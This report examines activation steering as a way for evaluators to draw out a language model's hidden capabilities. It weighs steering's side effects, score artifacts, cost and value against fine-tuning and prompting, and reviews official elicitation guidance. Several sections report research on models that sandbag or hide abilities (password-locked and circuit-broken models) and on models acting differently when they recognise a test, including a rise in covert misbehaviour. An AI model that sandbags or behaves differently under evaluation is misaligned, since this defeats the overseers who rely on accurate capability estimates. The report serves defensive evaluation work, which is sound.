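Steering with sparse-autoencoder features can do more damage. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into edits to several features. Across 14 such requests, average accuracy on 171 MMLU questions fell from 64.1% to 46.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 85.5% to 73.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Putting the same requests in the prompt didn't lower accuracy, so the edits caused the drop rather than the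 requests themselves. Steering the 8B model to be educational and accessible lowered its accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only one tool, at its default strength, and a gentler setting might do less harm. They also marked an answer wrong if the model left out the tag that introduces its final choice, so some of the loss may come from formatting errors. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar loss. Steering made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its benchmark scores, even on harmless questions. An evaluator would usually steer a model to refuse less, which might not lower scores as much.

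Steering doesn't always cause large losses in accuracy. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector to it, mostly preserved benchmark accuracy at every angle tested. In many cases the steered model scored higher than the unsteered one, although the rotation wasn't aimed at those benchmarks. A small gain on a capability test could therefore also be accidental. But in the broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which evaluated 23 methods on two models, no form of activation steering had a stronger effect than the prompt without also having worse side effects.

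### Scores that are too high

A steering vector can raise a score without improving the model's reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" (it follows) almost every time, even when the first statement was that Alice is married to Bob and the second was that Alice is married to Alice. It got 99.7% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

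In one experiment, a contrastive vector computed from a model's successes and failures at layer 13 of 16 raised accuracy on contradiction questions to 100% when it was added only on those questions. The same vector lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on 500 entailment questions, which the model already handled well, and all of the errors were false "contradiction" answers. An evaluator who saw only the first result could easily conclude that the model had been able to spot contradictions all along.

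The reason lies in how a late edit reaches the output. The model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation h with a vector w for that word. Ignoring the few layers in between, adding a·v changes the score to

**(h + a·v)·w = h·w + a·(v·w)**

The last term doesn't depend on the question, so the edit gives certain words a fixed bonus. In this experiment, successes on contradiction questions ended in the word "contradiction" and failures ended in "entailment", so the difference between them necessarily favoured "contradiction".

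Several controls support this explanation. Adding a fixed bonus directly to the word gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests. Steering only the final answer word produced the full gain, while steering only the reasoning before it produced none. A vector made after randomly shuffling which runs counted as successes also flipped the answers, but random vectors of the same length had no effect. Evaluators who compare a vector only with random ones could therefore miss that it merely favours a word, since such a vector can easily beat them.

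Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments. But they report perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used in the main test. If those figures are right, the same vector at a lower strength might have passed.

The researchers may also have been too sceptical of another result. On a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, steering raised accuracy on a test of family relationships from 0% to 100%. Without steering, the model had mostly repeated itself or written unrelated text, and the right label appeared anywhere in its output only 12% of the time. The researchers conclude that the vector forced out a label that happened to be correct. But Llama scored 50% on this test by always answering "entailment", so no single label could have scored 100%. Steering may have revealed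 an ability that the model had but failed to show.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a simple test for this kind of bias, which keeps the task the same but changes which label stands for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match them. An evaluator can also swap the labels and check whether the gain from steering remains.

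Answer letters can also bias a steering vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed vectors from two-option questions on 40 datasets. They randomised which option was A so that the letter wouldn't affect the vector. Many vectors still worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No", so balancing the examples is not enough to remove the bias.

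If steering makes a sandbagging model favor one answer letter, the higher score can look like recovered knowledge. The password-locked Qwen2.5 7B described earlier scored 94% with the password and 0% without it. A vector that made it answer B every time would score about 25% if the correct letters were evenly spread. By the usual formula, that recovers (25 − 0) / (94 − 0), or 27% of the gap, even though the model used no knowledge of science. Asking for written answers would expose this bias, as well as the kind of incoherence that cut one circuit-broken model's apparent recovery from 89% to 35%.

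### Why a null result says little

If steering doesn't raise the score, the model may lack the ability, but steering vectors often fail to elicit abilities that a model certainly has. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It used 11 easy tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, and tried to replace the solved examples in a prompt with either a function vector or a task vector. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads while the model reads solved examples. A task vector copies the whole activation at one layer.

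For each vector, the table shows the share of combinations of model and task in which the steered model came close to its own score with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least half the five-example score | At least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The search covered every layer, eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads, or 2,048 combinations on a model with 32 layers. The researchers reported the best score on the test words themselves, so the results overstate how well the vectors work. Even so, in almost half of the cases the function vector scored more than 10% below a prompt with five examples. At the default settings, it usually missed more than half of what the model could do.

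Da Silva and colleagues also could not predict which settings a new model would need. In the original work on function vectors, about ten attention heads were enough for the model studied, but on one task Mistral 7B showed no effect until the vector included 128 heads. The researchers compared the models' architectures and found no difference that explained which ones responded to steering. So if an evaluator applies a published paper's settings to a different model and finds no effect, the evaluator has learned very little about that model.

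Steering can also have effects that cancel out and leave the average score unchanged. On several of the datasets that Tan and colleagues studied in 2024, steering pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. If a vector corrects 20 answers out of a hundred and spoils 20 others, the score stays the same. Some of the corrected answers will be lucky guesses, but comparing the results question by question would at least show that the vector had an effect.

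Some models can recover from steering partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. For example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability and steered it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability reasonably well, although the steering was still on.

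While steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. A prompt telling the 70B model to get back on track if it noticed itself wandering raised its rate to 14.8%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. However, an unsteered model also restarted when given an off-topic opening, so a steered model may notice that its text is off-topic without detecting the steering.

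At a rate of 3.8%, recovery of this kind would explain few null results. But the count includes only restarts that the model announced, so it could have missed others. The steering was also deliberately unhelpful, and steering towards the right answer gives a model less to correct. Resistance could matter more for a vector meant to make a model believe something false, such as that it isn't being tested.

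### Does steering get harder as models grow?

The post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering may stop working on more capable models. If steering is too weak, the model recovers from it, and if it is too strong, the model stops making sense. Steering works only in the range between, and if that range narrows as models improve, it will eventually disappear. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* found such a range in practice, with scores peaking at moderate strengths and then falling as the models became less fluent and less likely to follow instructions.

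The post describes a small test in which its author asked Google's Gemma 3 models what type of bird a caracara is (it's a falcon) and steered them toward "owl". The steering vector came from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the bird. The author increased the strength until the model said "owl", and measured damage with five simple Python problems. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while still writing working code, but the largest ones became incoherent before they said "owl". On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of strengths that changed the answer without damaging the model also narrowed as model size increased.

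The author presents this only as a warning sign, and suspects that a specific, well-known fact is unusually hard to override. A model's guess about whether it is being tested is vaguer and might be easier to change. In the replies, one reader objects that this was the simplest form of steering, and that better methods may keep pace with larger models. The developer of AntiPaSTO reports finding no clear limit in Gemma 3 models up to 12B. The author answers that steering would then depend on someone continually finding better methods, which is worse than having one that keeps working.

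Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether steering works less well on larger models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that contrastive vectors had less effect on larger Llama 2 models. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), OLMo 7B gave significantly better results than OLMo 32B in eight of 16 configurations and worse results in two. But in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), researchers could steer 5 of 23 concepts on the smallest Pythia model and 9 on one with 6.9 billion parameters. Auto Steer also did less damage to Llama 70B than to Llama 8B, and task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven of the largest models that Da Silva and colleagues tried.

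Most of these experiments put a topic or a false answer into a model's output, which isn't what a capability evaluator needs. Reference-grafting is closer to that need, and it worked almost as well on a locked 32B model as on small ones. Anthropic's edits also changed the behaviour of much more capable Claude models. So there is no good evidence yet that steering fails on large models for an evaluator's purposes, but few tests have used models of that size.

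A null result from steering is more informative if the evaluator has checked that steering works on the model being tested. One way to check is to train a copy of the model to hide an ability, as METR suggested for testing a whole evaluation, and see whether steering recovers it. A null result on the original model is some evidence that it isn't hiding an ability if steering worked on the copy, and almost none otherwise. Even if steering worked on the copy, the original could be hiding an ability in a different way.

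### Checks before a steered score counts

The evaluator should first choose the layer, strength and prompt on practice questions, record those settings, and then run the final test on new questions. A real effect should also appear on the new questions. In Raj's experiments, the average change in behaviour was 0.125 on the practice questions and 0.124 on the new ones. But each of those practice sets had at least 68 questions, and settings chosen using ten solved items would depend much more on luck.

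The next step is to repeat the final test with random vectors of the same length at the same layer and strength. With 20 of them, a steering vector that was no better than random would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of scoring highest. This check is especially important for models told to sandbag, because almost any disturbance might stop them from sandbagging. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so Raj also scaled random vectors until they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real steering vector did. The real vectors still had far more effect on the behaviour being steered.

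Comparing a steering vector with random vectors won't catch every problem. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544 on a Qwen model, compared with 0.175 for a random direction, but three other non-random directions had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. An evaluator should therefore also try vectors made for other purposes, and add the steering vector on questions that the model already answers correctly. If those answers all change to the same letter or word, the gain probably comes from a bias toward that answer.

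At least part of the final test should use free-form answers, scored for both correctness and coherence. Raj's vectors could make models choose made-up answers more or less often on multiple-choice questions. But when the models wrote freely, steering in either direction raised the average score for making things up from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. For a capability test, the evaluator should read some of the answers that steering corrected and some that it made wrong, to see whether only the format changed.

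Finally, a fair comparison requires tuning prompting and fine-tuning as much as steering. If an evaluator tries 50 combinations of layer and strength, then compares the best with the first prompt that came to mind, any advantage for steering may come only from having made 50 attempts.

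## How much of a fixed effort budget should steering get?

Evaluators have little time to tune every method equally. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, suggests at least 20 business days for designing, debugging, running and analysing most evaluations. In a 20-day evaluation, each day spent on steering takes up 5% of the time that could go to better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. If the evaluator has good training data, steering should usually get no time until fine-tuning stops helping. Without such data, it could reasonably get two or three days.

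### What each method costs

Staff time is probably the main resource steering uses, but the papers that measure its overhead cover only computing time and memory. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, a typical example from 2026, reports that its method takes about 15 minutes to prepare and needs no GPU memory beyond what the model needs to run. Someone still has to write the contrasting examples, set up the software and read the steered model's outputs, and that work could easily take days the first time.

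The methods also differ in what an evaluator has to supply and search for.

| Method | Examples | What to tune | Extra memory | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | none to a few hundred | wording, tools, token budget | little | any inference system |
| LoRA | ten to thousands of solutions, or a way to score attempts | learning rate, rank, length of training | moderate | training code |
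| Full fine-tuning | same as LoRA | learning rate, length of training | very large | training code, often on many GPUs |
| Contrastive vector | two sets of contrasting prompts or answers | layer, strength, which tokens to steer | almost none | access to activations during a run |
| Trained vector | same as LoRA | layer, strength, learning rate | moderate | training code and access to activations |

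The memory savings apply mainly to contrastive vectors, which need only ordinary runs of the model. Training anything, even a single vector, requires backpropagating through the model, which takes more memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while full fine-tuning needs about 1,120 gigabytes before counting activations, using a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA avoids most of that extra memory because it trains so few parameters, so steering's advantage over LoRA is much smaller than its advantage over full fine-tuning.

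Searching for a good layer and strength can take longer than computing the vector, as it did for Hsu and colleagues, whose searches on a 70B model took almost three hours per task. Evaluators also have to repeat the search for each new model.

Steering takes less time per task when the same software is reused. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software takes four days to set up and each task then takes half a day. Steering on one task would take four and a half days, but steering on 20 tasks would take 14 days, or 0.7 days each. An organisation that tests many models with the same software can therefore justify steering more easily than a team doing a single evaluation.

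### Keeping inference fast

Adding a steering vector takes almost no computing time. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that fixed vectors added negligible delay on two Gemma 2 models, while its own more complex method took 1.39 to 1.52 times as long per token. The larger problem is that fast inference software doesn't usually let users edit activations during a run, and the research tools that do can be very slow.

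In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured this on one GPU with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They built steering into vLLM, a widely used program that runs models quickly by processing many requests together. The table shows the speed for long answers in batches. In every row except the first, they steered at all 28 layers.

| Software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 7,563 |
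| EasySteer | 7,074 |
| pyreft | 653 |
| repeng | 317 |

EasySteer was only 6.5% slower than vLLM, while pyreft and repeng, two older steering tools, were about 12 and 24 times slower. Testing 50 combinations of layer and strength on 200 questions, with 500-token answers, would generate 5 million tokens. That would take about 12 minutes with EasySteer and 4.4 hours with repeng. Either is manageable, but these times are for a small model. The same slowdown on a large model or a day-long agent task could use up the whole budget.

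A model that needs several GPUs is harder to steer because the software splits its activations between them and discards them as it goes. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered models up to Llama 3.1 70B, using four GPUs and no extra passes through the model. Their tests shifted answers to multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power, which shows that the software works but not that steering raises capability scores. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters and often send each token through only some of their weights. None of these speed measurements covers such a model, so an evaluator should allow time to deal with software failures.

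The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector at every token and doesn't need special software. It is equivalent to adding a constant to one layer's output, so an evaluator can write that constant into the model's files and run the result like any other model, provided the inference system accepts a constant there. This won't work for reference-grafting, where the size of the edit depends on the current activation. A LoRA is even easier to run than a fixed vector, because the evaluator can merge it into the weights after training and run the model at its normal speed.

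### What a steered score is worth

The evaluator reports the best valid score from any method. Let S be the steered score and B the best score from everything else. If S is lower than B, the evaluator has lost some time but the reported score doesn't change. The value of steering in points is therefore

**E[max(0, S − B)]**

where E means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It matters that B is the best alternative and not the model's score without help. By this formula, Hsu and colleagues' large gain on GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 7B was worth nothing, because a prompt that stated the task did slightly better.

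The following two cases use assumed probabilities, which no experiment has measured, to show how the decision works. In both cases, the evaluator has three days left and has already tried the obvious prompts.

In the first case, the evaluator has 2,000 good solutions and a well-tuned LoRA. Steering has a 5% chance of adding 3 points and otherwise adds nothing, so its expected gain is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points. Three more days of fine-tuning, perhaps with cleaner data, have a 30% chance of adding 2 points, for an expected gain of 0.6 points, four times as much. Steering would need a 20% chance of adding 3 points to match that.

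In the second case, there are no solutions to train on, and an expert has to mark every attempt, so reinforcement learning isn't practical. Steering has a 30% chance of adding 8 points, for an expected gain of 2.4 points. Spending the three days on better tools has a 40% chance of adding 5 points, for an expected gain of 2.0. Steering is slightly better, but the tools would be the better choice if steering's chance of success were below 25%.

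For a model that is already trying, 30% looks generous. Han and colleagues' ordinary contrastive vectors improved only a third of the reasoning scores, by at most 2 points each, so their average value across all the scores was at most about 0.67 points. For a model that refuses or holds back, 30% could be too low, because steering has sometimes recovered a lot of ability from such models. But a developer can often deal with refusals by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and that version's score then becomes part of B.

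The alternatives to steering can also work very well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget. Raising a token limit costs money but takes almost no staff time, so an evaluator should try it before steering. In the second case, the evaluator could also pay the expert to write solutions, which would make fine-tuning possible.

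Luck can make steering look valuable even when it isn't. Suppose S and B have the same true average of 50%, and the evaluator measures each on 200 questions. If the errors were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points, and

**E[max(0, S − B)] ≈ 0.4 × 5 = 2 points**

An evaluator who reported the higher score would gain about 2 points on average from luck alone, nearly as much as steering added in the second case. Using the same questions for both methods usually reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

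The remedy is to choose the method on one set of questions and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, suggests using 2 to 5 questions for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that could leave about 50 for the final score, giving it a standard error of about 7 points, too large to reliably detect a 3-point gain. The network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator looking for small gains should keep more questions for the final score.

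### When the score is near a threshold

Extra points matter only if they change a decision, but so far every point has counted equally. Suppose the developer must add stricter safeguards if the model scores 70 or more. An extra 3 points in the first case would trigger them if the best score is 68, while an extra 8 points in the second case would change nothing if the best score is 40. The attempt worth 0.15 points can therefore matter more than the one worth 2.4.

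Near the threshold, it makes more sense to multiply the chance of changing the decision by the harm of a wrong decision. With a 5% chance of success, three days of steering break even if missing the danger is as bad as losing 60 working days (3 / 0.05). Releasing a model that helps people attack power companies could easily be worse than that. So even a small chance can justify trying steering, but only after the better options. In the same example, more fine-tuning has a 30% chance of adding the 2 points needed to reach 70, so it is six times as likely to change the decision.

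A safety margin can serve the same purpose with less effort. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how OpenAI complies with Californian and European rules, treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. With a 5-point margin in the example, stricter safeguards would start at 65, so the model that scored 68 would get them regardless of the steering result.

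The margin only moves the threshold, so a 3-point gain would now matter for models that score between 62 and 65. If steering fails to raise the score, an evaluator still shouldn't shrink the margin, because steering often fails on models that have the ability.

### Why not just train the model?

The case for putting the whole budget into training draws on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that general methods using lots of data and computing power tend to beat hand-made adjustments. Steering looks like a hand-made adjustment because someone changes a few of a trained model's activations using a set procedure and some guesswork. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do a task could instead train it on that task, with better data or a better reward.

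This argument is especially strong for capability evaluators, who only want the best score and can throw the trained copy away afterwards. They have less need for a light edit that can be switched off, which a company may prefer for changing its chatbot's tone. Training also works directly towards the score, whereas a contrastive vector comes from a difference between two sets of activations that may have little to do with success. In most direct comparisons so far, fine-tuning has done at least as well as steering.

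But training doesn't always produce what its designers want. If a model never tries a dangerous approach during reinforcement learning, it never earns a reward for it, so training can't make that approach more likely. Editing activations doesn't depend on what the model tries in the same way, although it can fail for other reasons.

Steering can also use concepts that the model learned in training, even when an evaluator doesn't know how to describe them in a prompt or find examples of them. This is a better argument for sparse-autoencoder features, or for searches without a target, than for vectors made from contrasting instructions, since an evaluator can put those instructions in the prompt. Still, a contrastive vector is less able to fit accidental details than a large fine-tuning run on the same prompts, so it might capture the intended concept more cleanly.

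Another argument for putting a little effort into steering, even if fine-tuning is usually better, is that steering may catch hidden abilities that fine-tuning misses. Suppose fine-tuning misses a hidden ability 20% of the time and steering misses it 60% of the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), so adding steering catches 8 more hidden abilities out of every hundred. But if steering always fails when fine-tuning does, adding it doesn't catch any more.

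The evidence is mixed on whether steering and fine-tuning fail in the same cases. Neither grafting nor fine-tuning recovered much from Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models, but Hsu and colleagues' steering method overcame refusals that LoRA fine-tuning barely changed. It therefore makes sense to try steering where fine-tuning is known to be weak, such as when there is very little data or the model may avoid the behaviour during training. Evaluators would probably find much less by running it after every successful fine-tuning run.

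### Using steering to explain a low score

Steering can also help diagnose why a model fails, even if the evaluator never reports a steered score. Suppose a model fails most of a set of hacking tasks, either because it is quietly avoiding them or because it can't use the tools. The two explanations are equally likely, and the evaluator has time to fix only one problem. The right fix would add 10 points and the wrong one would add nothing, so choosing at random gains 5 points on average. A steering test that reliably identified the cause would raise that gain to 10.

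Now suppose the evaluator first steers the model away from refusing on a few practice tasks and checks whether it makes more serious attempts. If this test identifies the right problem 70% of the time, the average gain rises to 7 points, so the test is worth 2 points (again using assumed numbers), minus whatever the same time would have gained elsewhere. The formula for the best score would value the test at zero, because the final score comes from a version of the model that doesn't refuse or from better tools, not from steering.

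Evaluators should read the transcripts of failed runs first, because this usually separates spurious failures from real ones with less effort than steering. Steering helps when the transcripts don't reveal why a run failed. According to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Anthropic read the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Such readings show that the model may have recognised a test, but not whether this affected its answers. Evaluators can check for an effect by using steering to raise or lower the awareness and seeing whether the score changes.

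Some of these checks don't require steering. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing the parts where the model speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such speculation lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This method requires control over the model's reasoning text but not its activations, and it works only for reasoning that the model writes down.

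Another option is to give the model a reason to underperform and see whether it does. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores might block its deployment or cause it to lose abilities. The model still answered correctly, although its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator who got that result would know that test awareness was present but would have little reason to think it had lowered the score.

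### What official practice asks for

None of the official guidance or OpenAI documents described here mentions activation steering as a way to elicit capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise each other's work. This summary of the protocol doesn't mention fine-tuning either. The institute appears to take elicitation seriously despite omitting steering, since it cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. It also asks researchers to run a pilot study and report negative results, both of which would help anyone deciding whether to try steering.

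The network's guidance from July 2026 covers automated tests by outside evaluators, so it concentrates on prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort. It recommends small trial runs before expensive ones. But it doesn't specify which steps an evaluator with limited resources should prioritize, which a team considering steering has to decide.

The European code comes closest to covering steering. Developers who sign it promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which must minimise both under-elicitation and the risk of deception, including sandbagging. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but not steering. If a steering method became the most reliable way to detect sandbagging, a developer could hardly call its elicitation state of the art without it. The code also requires developers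 to match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and, where appropriate, to give evaluation teams access to activations and gradients, which the teams could use for steering.

Developers' own rules are similar. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It gives fine-tuning as an example of an added step if OpenAI plans to release the weights. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI has to either use a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do or find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging. Steering could be such a method, although the framework doesn't mention it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework was being rewritten in August,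 so these terms may change. METR goes further on training in its 2024 guidelines, asking for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, whether or not anyone plans to release the weights.

Apollo Research proposes that if developers use steering to reduce test awareness in their own safety tests, they should let outside evaluators do the same through an interface that doesn't give them the model's weights. The proposal is about tests for loss of control, which often measure what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do. But a capability evaluator could use the same interface to check whether test awareness lowers a model's score, and the developer would already have built most of the software.
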